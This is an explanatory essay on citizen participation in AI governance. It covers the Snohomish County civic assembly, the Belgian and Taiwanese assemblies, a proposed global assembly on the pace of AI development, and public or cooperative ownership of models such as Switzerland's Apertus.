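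The assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026. The fullest account is KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Its reporter had helped prompt the assembly with earlier work on city officials' use of ChatGPT, and also answered members' questions there. Members learned that the county was already using Microsoft Copilot, Flock licence-plate readers and Cora, a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked why they were there if the county had already started.

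During the second weekend, members acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim's call to an AI operator that did not recognise the urgency. They then wrote proposals, pinned them to the walls and commented on each other's. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an audited error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of 5%.

Finally, members voted anonymously, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. With 29 voters, this meant 24 votes, so any six people could block a proposal. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals.

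Only one proposal won every vote. It would let the county use AI only when it is the best solution to a problem, after considering matters such as accuracy and accountability. More than 95% of members wanted an employee to check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and to offer a way to appeal. Other successful proposals would require the county to:

- tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff use AI to answer their emails
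- keep humans as the final decision-makers
- audit each system at intervals that depend on its risk
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- create a permanent oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

Under one proposal, the county would use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 23 of 29 votes (79%) and failed by one vote. The final report still listed it among the proposals with "broad support".

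### What steered the Snohomish assembly

The question put to members probably had the most influence. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient, which assumes that the county will use AI. Hillary Moralez, a member, arrived hoping to "stop everything" but came to see this as "completely not an option". She also said that other members had shown her how AI could help with translation, so the discussion may have changed her mind. But if members had been asked whether the county should use AI, stopping its use would have remained an option.

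Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators dismissed worries about the environmental effects of data centres and kept returning to the set question. Civic Genius replied that it had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to include them as an appendix. But the county council does have some control over data centres. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reports that in June the council paused their development for at least six months. The pause suggests that the facilitators read the county's powers too narrowly, though nothing suggests that the assembly prompted it.

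Members heard from university researchers, a law professor, technology company employees and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from county staff. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence. This stopped officials from steering the members, but it also meant that members wrote rules for people they could not question. The evaluation was less independent, because the Federation for Innovation in Democracy, an expert body on assemblies, both advised on the design and agreed to assess the process.

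### What the county has done since

Assembly members were due to present their report to the council on 8 July 2026. Five days later, Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reported that the council had recognised the assembly's work. The Herald had expected the council to respond more fully after public hearings, giving reasons for accepting or refusing each proposal. By early December, no council vote on any of the 35 proposals had been reported, though county records may show steps that the press did not cover.

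Mead had warned that the council would probably not adopt everything, but said it would be "a disappointment" if councillors filed the proposals away. Five months is not long to turn 35 proposals into law, but the council could have adopted a simple one by now, such as labelling emails that staff write with AI.

### Belgium and Taiwan

Two national governments had already held assemblies on AI in 2024.

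| | Snohomish County | Belgium | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | County council, through a non-profit | National government | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Mandate | Recommend how the county should use AI | Advise on the EU's approach to AI | Advise on AI-generated scams and false information online |
| Members | 29 | 60 | About 450 |
| Time | Three weekends | Three weekends | One day, online |
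| Effect on policy | No adoption known by December 2026 | None on the AI Act | A law on online fraud followed within four months |

Belgium held its panel while it chaired meetings of EU ministers, which gave panel members an unusually direct route to European governments. But EU negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The panel was too late to influence that text, though it could still advise on how to apply the Act or what to do next.

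Taiwan held its citizens' assembly before it legislated. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people from those who volunteered. They met in small groups by video to discuss, among other things, fake advertisements in which AI imitated celebrities. Members strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers' identities. In July 2024 Taiwan passed a law that requires these checks and can make platforms that fail to act share liability for victims' losses.

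This is the best example so far of an assembly on AI that preceded a matching law, but it doesn't prove that the assembly caused the law. Scam advertisements were already a major public complaint, and the government was preparing measures against them. The assembly may have mattered more by showing politicians that voters would support strict rules for platforms. The ministry that asked the question also worked on the response, which helped.

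### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Taiwan can regulate advertisements within its borders, but no single country controls how fast the world's companies develop AI. In September 2026 the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister during its 2024 assembly, proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

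Landemore and Tang wrote after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that AI development should slow down. They argue that two linked races keep development going, one among American companies and the other between the United States and China. The second race helps excuse the first, because companies and officials argue against binding rules by warning that China would win.

Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think they are closer to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but will take the hare if they doubt that the others will stay.

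The invented payoffs below show how this works with two developers, A and B. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to slow down, A does best by slowing down too, since 4 is more than 3. If A expects B to race, A should race, since 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one happens depends on what each side believes about the other. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A should therefore slow down only if:

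4p > p + 2, so p > 2/3

Trust becomes harder with more competitors. If A has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is below two thirds, so A would race even though each rival is individually trustworthy.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the competitors need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide some verification. But the companies bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Chinese officials, for example, would have little reason to believe an organisation that Anthropic had invited in if it reported that Anthropic had slowed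 down.

### Could an assembly without enforcement power reassure rivals?

An assembly's lack of enforcement power matters less in a stag hunt, because the players would rather keep the agreement than break it. In the example, an assembly could change A's decision by raising A's confidence in B from 60% to 70%. It could also settle what "slowing down" means, which the players need to know before they can do it together. People from many countries also have a better claim than a few executives to decide how much risk to accept.

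But the members could not check for themselves whether a company had slowed down. They would rely on inspectors, who would need companies and governments in both the United States and China to let them into data centres. Nuclear inspectors can check reactors around the world because states have signed treaties that let them in. Without similar rights, an assembly would have to rely on the invited evaluators whom Landemore and Tang consider inadequate.

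A lottery makes it hard for a government to choose its country's members, but it does not protect them from pressure afterwards. Members who live in China might fear contradicting their government, and American officials would know this. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about members who work for or depend on American technology companies.

The argument also fails if some players would rather win than slow down together. If A's payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, A should race whatever B does, so better information about B would not help. Some important players may think this way, since Zuckerberg and the White House have both opposed delay. They might change their minds if the danger became more obvious, but until then, getting them to slow down would require a binding agreement with penalties.

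An assembly could be useful as part of such an agreement. Governments would negotiate rights of inspection and penalties, while the assembly would recommend the limits and help appoint the inspectors. On its own, it would probably have as little influence as the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world deliberated on climate change. They presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate summit, but it had no evident effect on what governments agreed there.

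Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes a campaign to give citizens a regular place in international talks on AI. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, held events in Geneva, and later published recommendations for the next meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than two dozen organisations support the campaign, which is preparing a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Governments would only have to listen, which makes the proposal easier to carry out than a global assembly on the pace of AI but also easy to ignore.

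### Objections to assemblies

Critics often say that a few dozen people cannot speak for hundreds of thousands. As an opinion poll, the Snohomish assembly would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. But its 80% threshold gives considerable protection against an unrepresentative draw. If exactly half of the county would support a proposal after hearing the same evidence, the chance that at least 24 of 29 random residents would vote for it is about 1 in 3,700. This assumes that similar people are equally likely to volunteer and that members vote independently, although in practice they influence one another.

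Leaving out small minorities is a more serious problem, as it is in the companies' surveys. A random sample of 29 residents has a 56% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the county (0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.56). Appeals and complaints are a better way to hear from such people.

Members also depend on the experts they hear. One speaker in Snohomish was the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that helps governments buy products and services, and another was a city councillor who also works for Dell. Greene Barrett's enthusiastic article about the assembly quotes the chief executive at length and was written with his company's support. But the members voted for audits, appeals and an oversight board, none of which makes AI easier to sell. Assemblies can reduce the risk that speakers' interests sway members by inviting speakers who disagree, letting members call their own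 witnesses, and publishing who employs each speaker.

Assemblies are slow too. Snohomish's took almost a year from the council's vote to the final recommendations, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. Taiwan's assembly held its discussion in a single day, but its members had much less time to learn about the subject. An assembly suits questions that will still matter next year, such as whether a welfare office should score claimants at all, but it is a poor way to decide within days whether a particular model is ready for release.

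The democratic objection to citizens' assemblies is that voters don't elect the members and can't remove them. This matters little while elected councillors make the final decision, but much more if the assembly's decisions are binding. Himmelreich opposes mass participation in AI decisions but could accept an assembly that helps councillors decide. An assembly can also misjudge the public. In 2018 about two thirds of Irish voters agreed to remove a constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had recommended. But in 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly's work, although the government had changed some of the assembly's wording.

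### Ways to make recommendations bind

An assembly that only advises is on one of the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, cites a 2021 survey of four European countries in which 55% to 71% of respondents thought governments should have to carry out assemblies' recommendations. People find it easier to support such a requirement in general than after an assembly has recommended something they oppose.

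The mildest way to bind a sponsor is to require it to respond to the recommendations. In Snohomish, the National Civic League's page stated only that the council would "formally receive" them. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI, reports that the council had also agreed to respond. This matters because a council can receive a report and do nothing. A stronger rule would set a deadline and require a reason for each refusal. The council could still refuse everything, but residents would know why and could take its reasons into account at the next election.

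A guaranteed vote in the legislature forces politicians to take a position, but its effect depends on how the guarantee is worded. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or ministers who could issue regulations. The government then weakened or dropped many of them before parliament voted. When the members reconvened in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A rule requiring a vote on the assembly's own text would prevent the government from changing the proposals first, though parliament could still amend them.

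A referendum goes further by letting the whole electorate decide, which also answers the objection that nobody elected the assembly. But the sponsor can make a referendum hard to pass. In 2005 about 58% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system that an assembly had designed, but it failed because the government had required 60%. Referendums are also expensive and suit simple questions. A county could hold one on whether police may use face recognition, but it would be difficult to hold one on how often to audit 35 systems.

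The sponsor sets the question in all of these designs, whereas a standing assembly can choose its own. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has picked topics for temporary assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations and explain any refusal. Paris has a permanent assembly of 100 residents, and in 2024 the city council adopted a measure on homelessness that the assembly had drafted. Members of a standing body can also follow up on earlier recommendations, which the 29 residents of Snohomish have no formal power to do. Because members of a standing body may become insiders over time, Paris and the Belgian region replace them regularly.

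Snohomish's proposed oversight board could do some of this work on AI. To have real influence, it would need to hear about systems before the county buys them, choose which ones to investigate, and be able to force a council vote on withdrawing one. It would also need staff, since Oakland's volunteer commissioners struggled to get basic records from the police.

Even a binding recommendation applies only within the sponsor's authority. Snohomish County could stop its departments from using a chatbot, but it could not make OpenAI delay its next chatbot. A national legislature could do so if it gave a regulator the power to block dangerous models and required it to follow risk limits that the legislature had approved after hearing from an assembly.

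## Public and shared ownership of AI

Assemblies, courts and regulators act on AI systems they do not own. After they act, the owner still develops the next version and can end any voluntary consultation. Advocates of public and shared ownership want the public, or the people whose data and work go into AI, to own the assets instead.

The main assets in AI are the model, the data and the computers. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can alter it. Whoever controls the data can refuse to let others train on it, and whoever runs the computers can switch the system off. In 2023, Anthropic experimented with training a model on principles from the public. Because it owned the model, it could do this once and then have its own staff write the next constitution. If the thousand participants had owned the model, they could have insisted on keeping their principles.

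Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, argues that publishing an AI constitution cannot make up for the fact that no democratic body authorised it, and that public institutions should decide the principles governing AI. A law could achieve this without public ownership by requiring companies to train their models on principles the public had written. But laws mostly forbid things or attach conditions to them, while a public owner can also decide to build something that no company would find profitable.

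### Four ways to share control

| | Who owns it? | Who votes? | Who pays? | Who can shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded model | A government, university or public laboratory | Voters, but only for the politicians who set the budget | Mainly taxpayers | The public body, unless it has released copies |
| Cooperative | Its members | Members, normally with one vote each | Members, customers or grants | Members, by a vote |
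| Data trust or data commons | Contributors usually keep rights over their own data | Trustees in a trust; the community in a commons | Grants, or fees from data users | Either can cut off the data, but not a model already trained on it |
| Openly released model | The developer, though anyone can keep a copy | Nobody | The developer for training; each user for running it | Nobody, once copies have spread |

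One organisation can combine several of these forms. For example, a university could train a model with public money and data from a cooperative, then release it openly.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats collective arrangements as a third option between the market and the state. It draws on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. She found that several overlapping authorities can manage complex resources well without any one of them being in charge.

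In an ordinary data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people it came from. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) proposes a cooperative version in which those people make the rules themselves and can leave with their data if the trust breaks its promises. The threat of leaving is weak in AI. If one of 100,000 members leaves, the trust loses 0.001% of its membership, and any model already trained on that member's records retains what it learned from them. Members would have to leave together, before training, to have much effect, and they need an organisation and a vote to do that.

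### Apertus, a public model in Switzerland

The best-documented public model is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, about 40% of them in languages other than English.

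Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company and the project's main commercial partner, reports that the supercomputing centre contributed more than 10 million GPU hours (one specialised chip working for one hour) to Apertus and related models. This equals 4,000 chips running for about three and a half months. According to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the body that runs the federal universities also gave the wider research programme 20 million Swiss francs.

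In July 2026, the universities released version 1.5, which can also interpret images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds of openness: the weights, the data, the code, the training recipes and the values that guide the model's behaviour. Most "open" models from companies offer only the weights. Outsiders can check what Apertus learned from, and the licence lets anyone alter the model or sell products based on it. The developers also removed material from websites that had opted out of AI training, even when an older collection of web pages still contained it.

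People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, though Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* warns that downloads are a poor measure of use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 altered versions, including one for Southeast Asian languages. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Basel news site Bajour runs the model on local machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

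Other users have been less impressed. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions and found that its answers followed the available sources less closely than commercial models' answers did. Liip had not used it for any client. A specialist at Artificialy, a company that does use Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

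### Who wrote the Apertus charter

The values behind Apertus are set out in a charter of 11 articles, on subjects such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, the development team wrote the charter, drawing on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality and consensus. For controversial topics, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. Training then steered Apertus towards the higher-scoring answers. Even this public project therefore relied on a private company's model to interpret its values.

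After drafting the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it. On average, 97.3% agreed, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. Agreement was about 91% with them included.

The survey is weak evidence of public control. Participants could not propose an article or choose between rival versions, and few people would vote against preventing harm. The survey also asked about general principles, but the team mainly used the charter for controversial questions, on which people who share a principle often disagree. In Arnstein's terms it was consultation, as was OpenAI's much larger survey.

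The team planned to open the charter to wider public drafting. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by Public AI, the non-profit that hosts Apertus for the public, mentions a new name for the charter and closer adherence to it, but no public redrafting. Swiss voters influence the project only indirectly. They elect the parliament that funds the universities, and the federal government appoints the universities' supervisory board.

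EPFL has already tried a stronger method, a four-day citizens' assembly on AI with 40 members, which its AI centre held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. A similar assembly could redraft the charter. Because the universities own the model, they could promise to train its next version on the result without needing a company's permission.

### How a cooperative votes

*Data Cooperatives* (2025) defines a data cooperative as an organisation whose members pool their data, jointly control its use and share the benefits. Members keep their rights over their own data, and the cooperative manages the pooled data for them.

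MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, is a working example. People store copies of their health data in a personal account and decide for each research project whether to share them. Account holders can also join the cooperative, which gives them a say in how it is run. Swiss law sets the basic voting rules:

- Each member has one vote, however much money or data they contribute.
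- The members' general meeting elects the board and can dismiss it.
- A simple majority of votes cast decides ordinary questions, unless the cooperative's articles set another threshold.
- Changing the articles or dissolving the cooperative takes two thirds of votes cast.
- One tenth of the members can force a meeting.

In a cooperative of 5,000 people, 500 dissatisfied members could therefore call a meeting and, if they won a majority, replace the board. At Anthropic, four founders can outvote every other shareholder on most matters. But MIDATA account holders who do not join the cooperative have no vote, and neither do patients whose hospitals later use a model trained on the data. Members also control only the data, so a drug company that trained a model on it would own the model unless the cooperative had negotiated other terms.

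People can vote on a system without owning it. Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which a food charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to decide where donated food should go. Researchers built a small model of each participant's priorities, and these models ranked the possible recipients of each donation. The algorithm combined the rankings with a Borda count, which awards points by position. With three recipients, for example, each model's first choice would get two points and its second choice one.

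When run on past donations, the algorithm allocated more food to organisations in poor areas than the charity's staff had, and participants said they trusted it more. This is one of the few cases in which the people affected directly helped to set a system's priorities. However, their votes took effect only if the charity chose to follow the algorithm.

### The case for a public option

In his essay *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls for AI models funded by the US government that would compete with private ones without replacing them. He compares the public models to the postal service. Anyone could use them, and companies would have to match or beat their price, quality and ethical standards to keep customers.

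A public agency would also have to settle questions that companies now decide privately. Schneier's examples are whether to train on copyrighted works, who gets access when computing capacity runs short, and how to license models for policing or medicine. Citizens could influence these choices before training began, when outsiders normally have no formal role, through elections, public hearings or an assembly with a guaranteed vote.

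Apertus supports part of this argument, because its owners chose a purpose that the market had neglected. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The smaller version of Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100, while two other open models scored 3.5 and 0. The raters came from the developers' own circle, but they did not know which model had produced each translation, and the gap is too large for favouritism to explain. There is less evidence that a public model makes companies behave better, since it would have to be good enough to take customers from them.

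A public option also needs more than a trained model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people can do little with a model's weights without computers to run them, supporting software and continuing improvement. Companies improve their products by studying how people use them, and they keep what they learn private. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Apertus team had no such information for a year, until a partnership with the Swiss company Proton gave researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to cover the whole life of a model. Tan helps to run the service that hosts Apertus and would benefit from such funding, but the delay in getting feedback is good evidence for the argument.

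### The right to AI

Mushkani and colleagues go further than Schneier and propose a collective right to shape AI systems. They argue that millions of people produce the text, images and records that train AI, so a company that turns these into its own product is taking private control of something the public made. They conclude that communities should own and manage such data together, and they propose a ladder with four levels of control.

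1. Consumer-based: people use AI services and can fill in feedback forms.
2. Led by private organisations: companies take some public input but keep the decisions.
3. Government-controlled: the state sets binding rules and may consult the public on them.
4. Citizen-controlled: communities own training data through trusts or cooperatives, and assemblies oversee how organisations use and audit AI.

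Specialists would keep an important role even at the top level. In a hospital, for instance, the community might decide what a diagnostic system is for and which errors matter most, while doctors and engineers set its technical parameters. Mushkani and colleagues admit that communities may lack expertise or act on local prejudice, and they leave open who would pay.

The argument from data justifies a share in the benefits more clearly than it justifies control. Millions of people wrote the web pages in a training set, but they are not a community that can meet, and many people affected by a model contributed nothing to it. The ladder also fails to separate who owns a system from how much say the public has in it, since a government can own a model outright and still offer people only a feedback form.

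### Is a state-owned model any less centralised?

Public agencies have often been as unwilling as companies to share control. Amsterdam designed Smart Check itself, yet the welfare recipients on the city's Participation Council could not stop the project. A government that owned a widely used chatbot would have even more power, because it could influence what citizens read about the government while regulating the chatbot's competitors.

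The best protection is to separate ownership from political control. Apertus belongs to universities, which ministers cannot direct as easily as a department. Universities also seem to be more trusted. In a survey for the EPFL AI Center's assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities. Releasing the model openly also helps, because anyone who objected to a politically altered version could keep running the old one. But neither arrangement gives the public a vote. A law could give it one by reserving seats on the model's governing board for people chosen by election or lottery, and requiring the board to approve the charter and each release.

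### What open release gives away

Anyone who downloads an open model can change it without asking the developer. Mushkani worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal to adapt an open image generator so that its pictures of streets and parks better reflected what residents considered inclusive. When residents compared pictures from the two models, they preferred the adapted model's 700 times and the original's 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. The improvement was modest, but the group could not have retrained the weights of a closed model.

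Openly releasing a model lets people control their own copy, but gives them no say over copies run by others. Most people also lack the skills and computers to use the model, so in practice this control belongs largely to companies and researchers.

Open release also makes misuse easier. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because their developers can't afford continuing safety work. People who download Apertus have to agree to an acceptable use policy, but the universities cannot see how they use the model on their own computers. Nor can the universities recall a dangerous copy, so even a unanimous public vote to withdraw the model could not be enforced.

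Releasing the weights of a public model well behind the frontier probably adds little danger, because people who want to misuse AI can already download stronger models. The danger would be a much more serious objection to releasing a public model at the frontier. Its owner could keep the weights private and still publish the charter, the test results and the sources of the data. The public would then control the model through the owner's governing board, which could still shut the model down.

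### Can a public model matter if it is behind?

Public budgets are tiny compared with corporate ones. Current AI, a partnership founded at an international summit in Paris in 2025, is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. That is 0.6% of the $417 billion in future leases listed in Anthropic's prospectus. Tan and colleagues point out that European governments have also divided their money between so many national models that no project had enough computing power to reach the frontier. Public developers also depend on private suppliers. Apertus was trained on chips from the American company Nvidia, and SATW's *Compliant by design* describes Switzerland as lucky to have bought them before the United States restricted exports.

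The Apertus team replies that it is not trying to compete with frontier models, and for many public services it doesn't need to. Ticino's migration office needs accurate translation and confidentiality, and a model two years behind the frontier can provide both. With that alternative, Ticino could also refuse a commercial vendor that raised its prices or demanded the right to keep documents, unlike the British councils that have few suppliers.

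This reply works only where the public model is good enough for the job. Liip's clients did not yet have a real choice, and neither does an office that needs AI to carry out long tasks by itself, because Apertus is still weak at them. Governments could widen the choice by pooling their budgets and concentrating on a few public services. They would still need to regulate the most dangerous models, because a good translation service in Ticino does not give anyone a say in what OpenAI or Anthropic releases.
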